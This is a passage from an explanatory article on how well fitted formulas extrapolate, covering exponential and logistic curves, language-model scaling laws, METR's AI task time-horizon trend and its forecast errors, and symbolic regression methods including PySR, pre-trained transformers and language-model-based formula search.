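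An exponential formula predicts when a quantity will reach a given size better than it predicts the size at a given time. A culture that doubles every hour becomes a million times heavier in 19.93 hours. A formula with an hourly growth factor of 2.02 instead of 2 predicts 19.65 hours, only 17 minutes too early, even though its predicted weight at 19.93 hours is 22% too high. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, so the error in the predicted time grows only in proportion to the waiting time. Exponential curves fitted to AI progress can likewise predict the date of a milestone well even when their value for a particular year is poor.

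Real cultures run out of food, so the exponential form eventually fails as well. A common alternative is the logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. Moler fitted one to the US census and got an eventual population of 655.7 million, with the halfway point in 2018. He doubts this limit is realistic. All but the last of his 13 counts come from before the halfway point, so they contain little information about where the curve levels off.

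### What it helps to know in advance

A logistic curve is much easier to extrapolate if we know its limit K from another source, such as the amount of food in the dish. For a weight y, log(y/(K − y)) then follows a straight line, which amplifies errors less than any other non-constant polynomial. Far enough ahead, the prediction improves, because all logistic curves with limit K approach K.

Knowing a limit can also rule out a whole class of formulas. Sachdeva and Vishnoi point out that no polynomial stays close to e^(−x) for all positive x, because e^(−x) approaches zero while every nonconstant polynomial grows without bound. Ratios of polynomials can stay close to it over the whole range, and the best error shrinks exponentially as their degree rises. Trefethen considers such ratios the crucial tool for extrapolating functions that are analytic except at certain points, which include most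 functions in applications.

The function 1/(1 + x²) shows how much this can help. Suppose we know that the measured quantity is 1 divided by a quadratic. We can then fit a quadratic to the reciprocals of the measurements. If the fit is within 0.001 of the true reciprocals between −1 and 1, the Chebyshev limit puts it within 0.007 at x = 2, where the true reciprocal is 5. The predicted value there is therefore between 0.1997 and 0.2003, even though x = 2 is well beyond 1.414, where polynomials fail. This doesn't contradict Demanet and Townsend's proof that no method does better, because their proof relies on a function that isn't 1 divided by a quadratic.

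Knowing that a quantity is symmetric about zero reduces the worst possible error when the data cover only one side. Suppose a quantity follows a quartic, and our quartic fit is within e of it for x between 0 and 1. The error can be as large as 97e at x = 1.5 and 577e at x = −1. If we know that the quantity has the same value at x and −x, we can leave out the odd powers. The worst error then falls to 23.5e at x = 1.5 and to e at x = −1, because the value at −1 is the same as at 1.

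Units can determine almost the whole formula. The time a pendulum takes for a small swing might depend on its length, its mass and the strength of gravity. The only way to combine these into a time is √(length/gravity), multiplied by a number without units. Mass can't appear, because nothing else in the list could cancel its kilograms. Timing one pendulum is enough to find the number, and if we get it wrong by 1%, the prediction for a pendulum 100 times as long is also wrong by 1%. Programs that search for formulas can use the same reasoning to discard candidates. But it works only if the list includes everything that matters. It also can't determine how the angle of a wide swing affects the time, because an angle has no units and could enter the formula in any way.

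## How well have curves fitted to AI progress predicted what came next?

Developers and forecasters choose a formula for AI progress because it fits the results so far, not because a counting argument or law of physics requires it. They then spend money or make plans based on its predictions. Two such formulas are old enough to compare with later results. One predicts a language model's performance from its size and training data, and the other predicts the length of tasks AI systems will be able to complete.

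### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is higher when it gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, the amount of data and the computing power used for training (the compute). Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

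In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined two power laws in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

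To find such constants, developers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data. A program then adjusts the five constants to bring the logarithms of the predicted losses close to those of the measured losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) explains that the usual method squares small misses but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. The search can get stuck at constants that no small change improves, so the program starts from 4,500 different combinations and keeps the best result.

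Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less data. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because shifting compute between model size and data then no longer helps. If compute grows by a factor of c, the best model size therefore grows by a factor of c^a, where a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann's constants give a = 0.46, and the team advised increasing size and data about equally. Kaplan's earlier fit had led to different advice, with model size growing as compute^0.73 and data as compute^0.27, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much data, while one following Hoffmann would increase both about tenfold.

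DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.92) than for Gopher (1.97). Chinchilla did turn out better, so the formula ranked the two models correctly, even though Chinchilla was several times larger than any model used in the fit.

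The formula's constants were less reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the runs, read off a published chart, and got constants that differed from Hoffmann's by far more than chance would explain. Its estimate of B was 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293, compared with Hoffmann's 411. B is this uncertain because increasing B and β together can leave the curve almost the same over the fitted range. But rounding β alone from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens.

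Besiroglu and colleagues also considered Hoffmann's stated uncertainty for the exponent *a* implausibly small. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the check and gets an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width of the published one. The narrow interval reappears if each refit starts from the solution already found instead of from scratch. The central estimate is still about 0.50, which supports the advice to scale model size and data together. With 10,000 times the compute, the recommended model sizes at the two ends of the wider interval differ by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 8 between Kaplan's exponent and an exponent of 0.50.

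### Fits that agree until the data end

Even a good fit can leave the cost of the next improvement very uncertain. Suppose x is compute, in units where the smallest run is 1 and the largest is 100, and consider these two curves for the loss:

2 + x^(−0.3)

1.9 + 1.1x^(−0.248)

Both curves give a loss of 3 at 1 unit of compute and 2.25 at 100 units, and they differ by less than 1% in between. But reaching a loss of 2.05 takes about 21,700 units on the first curve and about 3,100 on the second. The second curve reaches a loss of 2 at about 16,000 units, while the first never reaches it. Because the loss approaches its floor so slowly, a small difference in the estimated floor makes a large difference in the predicted compute.

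Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same problem in four sets of real training runs. For each set, they looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard method, then compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

Some of that comes from the search for the best fit. The standard method's fitting errors were between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But a better search doesn't always help. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75.

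Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits. Their program divides the possible values of the formula's constants into regions, computes a lower limit on the fitting error in each, and discards the regions that cannot contain a good fit. Assuming the curve is a power law, the range of predictions from the remaining regions is certain to include the prediction of every near-optimal fit.

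### From loss to tasks

Most people care about what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes the task 0.6% of the time, compared with 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. As the error per step shrinks steadily, the success rate stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Success rates measured before the climb provide almost no information for fitting a curve.

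A change in training methods can also break the link. N and D describe a model's training on text. The formula has no term for reinforcement learning, in which developers train the same model further by rewarding correct answers. This may make the model much better at programming while N and D stay the same.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, so they must flatten eventually even if models keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids this ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete.

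### The time horizon

METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a collection, most of them in software. Each model attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and k controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which that probability is one half. Each horizon is a constant from a fitted formula, and the trend in horizons is a second formula fitted to those constants.

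Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Rounding this to an hour gives

h = 2^(m/7) hours

for a date m months later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the choice of an exponential. It fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a particular date. METR also decided against a logistic curve, because there was no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate its limit.

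The formula predicts a horizon of 2^(20/7) hours, or about 7 hours, for November 2026, 20 months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The prediction was too low by a factor of nearly four. The formula did not predict 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months late, although errors in a growth rate usually distort predicted dates less than predicted sizes.

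A different fitted range would have changed the forecast a great deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives doubling times for three periods. Starting from one hour in March 2025, they lead to these horizons for November 2026:

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
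| Since 2024 | 89 days | 116 hours |

The middle row comes close to 27 hours, but nobody could have known in advance which row to choose. All three fits also include models from later in 2025, so for part of the 20 months they are fitted to known results rather than predicting new ones.

In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted how long it would be by the end of the year. She recalls that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and put the middle 60% of her probability between 15 and 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours in November are close to her forecast of 24.

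### Changing the tasks

The 56 minutes and the 27 hours come from different collections of tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The new collection lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The trend became steeper, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed.

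The task collection changed again in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks. The 27-hour horizon is for tasks with checkable answers. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months that METR reported, so the two horizons evidently don't belong on the same trend line.

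The 12-hour starting point was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results, because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% success at longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published lowered the horizon to about 7 hours. METR considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

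The rate of growth is less sensitive to some of these problems than the horizons are. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test it.

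The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much easier jump for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models improved steadily at handling harder tasks, their time horizons would then grow quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards. The leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Their horizons have grown faster since then, so this unevenness doesn't explain the acceleration.

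### Other kinds of work

A trend in benchmark tasks may not hold for the work people do in their jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam converted the METR-style estimates from a broader index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

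METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a factor of 33 doesn't contradict its measurements. Naam's finding about growth is harder to reconcile with METR's results, because METR had found similar exponential trends in several fields, whereas OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. Four months is a short period, but anyone who uses the METR curve to predict the automation of office work is assuming that both kinds of horizon grow at the same rate.

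### A change of rate or the wrong curve

One explanation for the missed forecast is that progress was exponential but its rate changed, probably in 2024. On a logarithmic chart, this would look like two straight lines with different slopes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for such a change in four measures of AI capability and found acceleration in three, which mostly concerned programming and mathematics. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning heavily in those fields, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the change in training, too little for a reliable test.

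Alternatively, the data may never have established an exponential, and the true curve may have been bending upwards all along. The part of METR's trend before 2023 rests on three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR's comparison ruled out a straight line and a hyperbola, but a milder bend could have gone undetected. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would continue the decline. But METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, which used different tasks, was 89 days, so the doubling times may not be shrinking steadily.

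The trend could also keep bending upward if AI speeds up AI research, because each better model would help produce the next one sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research. However, a single doubling of the rate could also be a one-time change, whereas a feedback loop would have to keep raising the rate.

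New measurements will take a while to distinguish the two. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and continues the series in three ways:

| Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last, starting at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 89 hours | 272 hours | 389 hours |
| 24 | 291 hours | 2,743 hours | about 37,000 hours |

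After one year, the last two columns differ by a factor of only 1.4. We couldn't distinguish them from one model's horizon, because METR's confidence intervals have often covered a factor of two in both directions. After two years, the columns differ by a factor of nearly 14. The trend in the last column can't continue past 36 months, when its horizon becomes infinite.

Better data about past models could settle the question sooner. METR would need to run models from before and after 2024 on one fixed collection of tasks, with measured human times for both long and short tasks. If the rate changed once, the doubling time should be roughly constant before the change and roughly constant after it. If the rate was always rising, doublings should have been getting shorter before 2024 and should still be getting shorter now.

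## Do formulas found by machine hold outside the range of their data?

METR chose an exponential and then fitted its constants to the data. In symbolic regression, a computer searches for the shape of the formula as well. The program takes data points and a list of permitted building blocks, such as +, ×, sine and logarithm, and searches for a combination of those blocks that fits the data. Researchers usually test such programs on data from formulas they already know so that, unlike forecasters, they can immediately check the predictions and whether the program found the right formula.

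### Evolving a formula

The program stores each formula as an expression tree. The tree for 3x + 2 has five nodes. The top node, +, branches to 2 and to a × node, which branches to 3 and x. Changing, adding or removing a branch produces another formula, so the program can explore formulas by making small edits.

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, a program that evolves formulas this way. It starts with short random formulas, by default in 40 populations of 1,000. It then repeats these steps in each population:

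1. Draw a few formulas at random and hold a tournament, which the best of them usually wins.
2. Copy the winner and change part of the copy (mutation), or swap branches between two winners (crossover).
3. Put the new formula in place of the oldest one. Replacing the worst one instead could make the whole population settle on one kind of formula too early.

Every so often, PySR simplifies the formulas, adjusts their constants to fit the data better and copies good formulas between populations. It doesn't simplify after every step, because a useless formula can lead to a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y.

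Longer formulas can usually fit the data more closely, so PySR keeps the most accurate formula of each length. The user can then choose the most accurate one overall or use a score to choose. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (Ramlan and Kronberger, 2025) describes this score as the fall in the logarithm of the error from the next shorter formula, divided by the number of nodes added.

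Suppose the data are values of sin x for x between −1 and 1, with a typical measurement error of 0.001, and the program may use only arithmetic. The best formulas of various lengths are then:

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.003673 | |
| 0.9035x | 3 | 0.000569 | 0.93 |
| 0.9981x − 0.1576x³ | 9 | 0.0000011 | 1.04 |
| The same with an x⁵ term | 15 | 0.0000010 | 0.015 |

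The cubic has the highest score because the x⁵ term adds six nodes and barely reduces the error. If the building blocks included sine, sin x would need only two nodes and would score 8.2. The list of building blocks therefore limits which formulas the program can recover.

### Random and range hold-outs

The usual way to test a fitted formula is to hold back some of the data, often a fifth, chosen at random. For the sine data, the held-back points lie between −1 and 1, mostly with fitted points close by on both sides, so this tests interpolation. The cubic does nearly as well as the true formula on these points, with a mean squared error of about 0.0000011 compared with 0.0000010.

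To test extrapolation, we have to hold back a range, for example by fitting only points between −1 and 1 and testing on points between 2 and 3. The cubic gives 0.74 at x = 2, where the sine is 0.91, and −1.26 at x = 3, where the sine is 0.14. More random test points between −1 and 1 would not have revealed these errors.

Ramlan and Kronberger define extrapolation differently. They count a region as outside the data if it has few training points, even if it lies between the smallest and largest inputs. Results from such a test may be weak evidence of how a formula behaves beyond the last data point.

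### Learning to write formulas from random examples

An evolutionary search starts from scratch for every data set. Some researchers instead train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to produce a formula directly from data. They generate millions of random formulas, compute some points from each, and train the network to write the formula given those points. The training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the network can propose a formula for new data quickly.

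In *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer, the symbolic model, to write a recurrence from the first terms of a number series, and another, the numeric model, to predict the next terms directly. On new random recurrences with whole-number terms, of the kind used in training, the symbolic model got the next ten terms right for 78% of series and the numeric model for 70%.

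The order reversed on 10,000 series that the OEIS labels "easy":

| Terms shown | Symbolic, next term | Symbolic, next ten | Numeric, next term | Numeric, next ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33.4% | 19.2% | 53.1% | 27.4% |
| 25 | 34.5% | 21.3% | 54.9% | 29.5% |

d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to the many series, such as the primes, that have no formula in the symbolic model's vocabulary. The numeric model can still guess a plausible next term for those.

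When the symbolic model does find a valid recurrence, it can hold for ever. The series 0, 1, 1, 3, 2, 5, 3, 7, … lists the whole numbers from 0 with the even ones halved. From 25 terms, the model produced this unusual rule, where the division is rounded down:

a(n) = a(n−2) + n / (a(n−1) + 1)

Counting from 1, the rounded quotient is 1 at every odd position from 3 onwards and 2 at every even position. The halved numbers therefore go up by 1 and the others by 2, as they should, so the rule is right at every position.

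But the symbolic model's accuracy depended heavily on the range of numbers in its training data, where every series started with terms between −10 and 10. When d'Ascoli and colleagues drew the starting terms from −100 to 100 instead, its accuracy on series of decimal numbers fell from 61% to 28%, while the numeric model's stayed at about 60%.

### Two ranges to leave

A pre-trained method can be outside its range in two ways. The data may lie outside the range of its pre-training examples, so the method finds a worse formula. Or the formula may fit its data well but fail outside their range. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested the two separately in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025).

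Voigt and colleagues took 144 known formulas from SRBench, a standard benchmark, and computed 255 points from each. In one condition, the points came from the range used in a method's pre-training, such as −10 to 10 for the method NeSymReS. In another, they came from a smaller region within that range. In a third, they came from a region between −100 and 100 that didn't overlap with the pre-training range. The researchers then tested each fitted formula on new points from the region it was fitted to and on points from a different region.

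They compared PySR with four transformers and TPSR, a hybrid that uses one of the four, E2E, to guide a search. The table leaves out the middle condition. Each pair of values gives R² inside and then outside the fitted range, where an R² of 1 means perfect predictions.

| Method | Recovery, data in pre-training range | Recovery, data outside it | R², data in pre-training range | R², data outside it |
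|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 45% | 40% | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.62 |
| TPSR | 35% | 6% | 0.75, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.24 |
| NeSymReS | 31% | 4% | 0.39, 0.37 | 0.16, 0.07 |
| SymFormer | 12% | 0% | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.06, 0.00 |
| TF4SR | 4% | 0% | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.01 |
| E2E | 0% | 0% | 0.56, 0.39 | 0.56, 0.37 |

PySR has no pre-training, and its recovery rate changed little. NeSymReS, the best of the pure transformers, recovered 31% of the formulas from data in its pre-training range but only 4% from data outside it. A program that tried short formulas one after another recovered 35% in every condition.

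The 31% recovery rate understates what NeSymReS can do, because it was trained on formulas with at most three variables and some of the 144 formulas have more. It recovered 62% of the formulas with three variables. But that rate fell to 8% when the data came from outside its pre-training range, so the limit on variables doesn't explain the drop.

The same formula can be hard to recognise when its inputs are shifted. x² is clearly curved between −1 and 1, but between 100 and 101 it rises from 10,000 to 10,201 and stays within 0.25 of a straight line. Rescaling the data to a standard size doesn't restore the curve. Voigt and colleagues tested the four transformers on x² and found that even small shifts in the input usually prevented recovery. Small errors in the output values had the same effect on nearly all of them.

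E2E never recovered the correct formula, although its R² inside the fitted range was higher than that of any other pure transformer. Its formulas averaged about 20 operators, compared with 7 or 8 for PySR's. To test whether E2E's formulas captured any real structure, Voigt and colleagues took its formula for one two-variable physics problem and refitted the 12 constants to other two-variable problems. The average R² was 0.989. An ordinary cubic with 10 constants reached 0.996, so E2E's formula fit well mainly because it was flexible.

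### Three formulas for the same force

Voigt and colleagues also show what E2E wrote for a very simple law. The force on a charge q in an electric field E is F = qE. From data across its pre-training range, E2E produced

0.998qE

From a smaller region within that range, it produced

1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³

and from data outside the range,

1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E

All three are fairly accurate near their own data. Farther out, how badly a wrong formula does depends on which wrong terms it contains. If q and E are both 100, the true force is 10,000 and the formulas give 9,980, 212,100 and about 10,198. The second is about 21 times too large, even though its data came from within the pre-training range, because its q⁴ term eventually outgrows its other terms. The third also has the wrong form, but its extra terms grow more slowly than qE, so it stays within about 2%.

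### Networks made of formula parts

In 2016, Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert proposed the equation learner, a network whose units compute operations such as products and sines instead of the generic function used in most networks. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units and removes weak ones. The remaining connections can be read as a formula.

These networks struggle with division. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, explain the problem with the function 1/x and the model 1/(x + a), where the right answer is a = 0. Training shifts a in whatever direction reduces the total error, and each data point contributes a push proportional to

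a / (x(x + a)³)

If *a* is 0.5, points between −0.5 and 0 push it one way and all the others push it the opposite way. The pushes partly cancel, so training may stall or move *a* in the wrong direction. Garmaev and colleagues let the network's constants be complex numbers during training, so *a* can go around the problematic values on the real line. The network uses only the real part of its output as the prediction.

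They compared this version with PySR, an older equation learner that allows division, and SINDy, which combines terms from a fixed list. Each method received 128 points with inputs between −2 and 2, and the extrapolation test used inputs from 2 to 4 and from −4 to −2. These are the mean squared errors for three of the ten test formulas, inside and then outside the fitted range:

| Method | A quadratic | A logarithm of a quadratic | A ratio of two quadratics |
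|---|---|---|---|
| Older equation learner | 0.11, 130 | 1.9, 750 | 130, 84 |
| SINDy | 10⁻³⁰, 10⁻²⁸ | 1.1, 1,700 | 31, 33 |
| PySR | 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00006, 0.0000004 | 0.00005, 2.1 |
| Complex version | 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ |

The table rounds the smallest values to a power of ten. SINDy is almost exact on the quadratic because its list contains x and x², but fails on the other two because the list lacks the necessary terms. The older equation learner fits the quadratic moderately well inside the range and fails badly outside it. PySR had a lower out-of-range error than the complex version on six of the ten formulas and a higher error on the other four.

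On the logarithm, PySR did better outside the range than inside it. That formula is undefined for some inputs between −2 and 2 and changes steeply near them, but it is smooth from 2 to 4. An extrapolation test is therefore not always harder than an interpolation test, and a low error outside the range is weaker evidence if the function is easy to predict there.

### Formulas extracted from networks

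Another approach is to train an ordinary network first and then search for a formula that reproduces what it computes. Cranmer recommends this for data with many inputs, where a direct search for a formula is impractical but a network can still find the pattern. In 2020, he and other researchers used this method to extract a formula from a network trained on a simulation of dark matter. The formula generalised better than the network to data outside the training distribution.

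A formula derived from a network can hold outside the range of the data even where the network does not, because the search for the formula needs the network only inside that range, where the network is accurate. If the search finds the right form there, the formula also holds farther out, where training did not constrain the network. The formula loses this advantage if the network's errors lead the search to the wrong form.

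Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, use the network to run artificial experiments. Suppose the true formula is

5 log x₁ × (sin(x₂²) + 1) − 4

Their program varies x₁ while holding x₂ fixed and collects the trained network's predictions. A transformer then outputs the general form of the result, here a constant times log x₁ plus another constant. The program does the same for x₂, combines the two forms and fits the constants. Morales and Sheppard report that this method consistently recovered the original form, with interpolation and extrapolation errors similar to or lower than those of six other methods.

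Using one model to produce training data for another has worked less reliably. Ramlan and Kronberger used networks, decision-tree models and PySR formulas to generate artificial data where real data were sparse, then retrained other models with the added data. On the Pollen data set, adding data from the PySR formula with the best score more than doubled a network's error in the sparse regions, while adding data from the PySR formula with the lowest error improved every model. The artificial data contain no new measurements, so they help only if the model that produced them is accurate in those regions.

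### Formulas proposed by language models

Language models add scientific knowledge to the search for formulas. In a typical system, the model takes a description of the problem and writes candidate formulas as short programs. A numerical method then fits their constants, and the model uses the errors to revise its candidates.

This is hard to test because language models were trained on textbooks that contain the well-known formulas. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the error on well-known physics equations often dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests recall. They therefore built 239 less familiar problems. For 111, they rearranged a known equation to solve for a different variable. The other 128 combine standard terms with invented ones, such as a reaction rate that includes kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

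The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the invented equations, the highest score in any field was 28%, in materials science. These scores are somewhat lenient as measures of recovery, because GPT-4o, which judged the formulas, ignored the values of constants. All the systems that Shojaee and colleagues compared on the invented problems had larger errors outside the fitted range than inside it, and the gap was widest in chemistry and biology.

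Those results came from old models, and later systems have done much better on the same benchmark, even with small models. In *L2G-SR*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a second network that estimates how far a candidate's expression tree is from that of the unknown true formula. They trained it on pairs of artificial formulas whose distance they could compute. The system chooses which formula to revise by its fit to held-back data in half of the search rounds, and by this estimated distance in the other half.

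In one physics problem, the system chose a formula with about 20 times the error of an alternative because the chosen formula had a smaller estimated distance. Revising that formula led to a nearly perfect one. When Huang and colleagues replaced the distance estimate with the fit across the physics problems, the share of accurate formulas fell from 89% to 74%, although the 74% figure varied a lot between runs.

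They also scored the finished formulas outside the fitted range. A formula counts as accurate if its predictions are within 1% of the true values, after the 5% of test points with the largest relative errors have been dropped. Each pair gives the percentage of accurate formulas inside and then outside the range, for systems built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B:

| System | Physics | Materials | Chemistry | Biology |
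|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2G-SR | 89, 91 | 100, 100 | 85, 69 | 68, 67 |
| A-SR | 27, 25 | 84, 100 | 32, 25 | 50, 46 |
| RESTART | 6, 10 | 67, 90 | 60, 42 | 22, 19 |
| SR-Scientist | 23, 22 | 52, 75 | 64, 35 | 21, 23 |

L2G-SR kept nearly all its accuracy outside the range except in chemistry. In materials science, the three other systems scored higher outside the range than inside, so the 1% test was evidently easier to pass outside it. Dropping the worst 5% of points also makes the test more lenient, especially if errors grow with distance, since the dropped points would then be the farthest.

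The remaining failures can produce very large average errors. Huang and colleagues measure error on a scale where always predicting the average value scores 1. In chemistry, L2G-SR's error rose from about 0.000001 inside the range to 0.19 outside it. On a problem about an oscillating system, RESTART's error was 0.004 inside the range and about 2 × 10²⁰ outside it, averaged over three runs.

### Does the right formula explain good extrapolation?

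A formula equivalent to the true one is correct everywhere, so a system that finds one will extrapolate well. It is less clear that this explains most of the good extrapolation in these experiments. Shojaee and colleagues found that systems that identified more of the correct forms were also accurate on more problems outside the fitted range, but a better search could improve both scores without one causing the other.

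When Voigt and colleagues tested PySR on data from outside the pre-training ranges, it recovered 40% of the formulas. Its average R² was 0.79 inside the fitted range and 0.62 outside it. If each recovered formula scores 1 in both tests, the other 60% must average 0.65 inside and 0.37 outside. E2E, which recovered none, averaged 0.56 inside and 0.37 outside. So when PySR found the wrong formula, that formula extrapolated about as badly as E2E's flexible curves, and PySR's advantage outside the range came from the formulas it recovered.

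Recovery isn't necessary, however. d'Ascoli and colleagues gave their model values of the Bessel function J₀, which describes waves on a circular drum and has no exact formula in the model's vocabulary. It answered with

(sin n + cos n) / √(πn)

which is wrong by 0.014 at n = 1, by 0.0008 at n = 10 and by 0.0001 at n = 100. The formula is not equivalent to J₀, but it approaches J₀ as n grows, so it becomes more accurate farther out.

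A formula also needs accurate constants, even if its form is right. Huang and colleagues compare x − x³/6, a close match for sin x near zero, with e^(1.05x), which has the same form as e^x but a slightly different constant. Between 0 and 1, the first is within 1% of sin x, while the second is up to 5% higher than e^x. A search guided only by fit would therefore rank the wrong form above the right one. At x = 10, e^(1.05x) is 65% too high, but x − x³/6 gives −157 when sin x is −0.54.

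Measures of form can also miss important differences. The distance that Huang and colleagues use ignores the values of numbers, including exponents, so it treats x² and x³ as identical. The benchmark rule that Voigt and colleagues follow counts a formula as recovered even if it differs from the true one by a constant amount or a constant factor, so a formula that always gives twice the true value would count.

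Outside a benchmark, nobody has the true formula to compare with. Garmaev and colleagues use a low error outside the fitted range as a practical sign of recovery, and this test would have shown that the cubic fitted to the sine data was wrong. But passing such a test supports a formula only over the range tested. If the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 were fitted between −1 and 1, it would pass a test from 1 to 1.5, where it is within 0.4% of sin x. At x = 10, however, it gives 677, while sin x never exceeds 1.

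## Do neural networks extend a rule they learned only from examples?

PySR outputs a formula that anyone can read and evaluate at a distant input, while an ordinary neural network outputs only predictions. Whatever rule the network has learned is spread over thousands or billions of adjustable weights, so people usually have to test it outside its training range to find out whether the rule holds there. For the simplest networks, people can tell from how the network is built.

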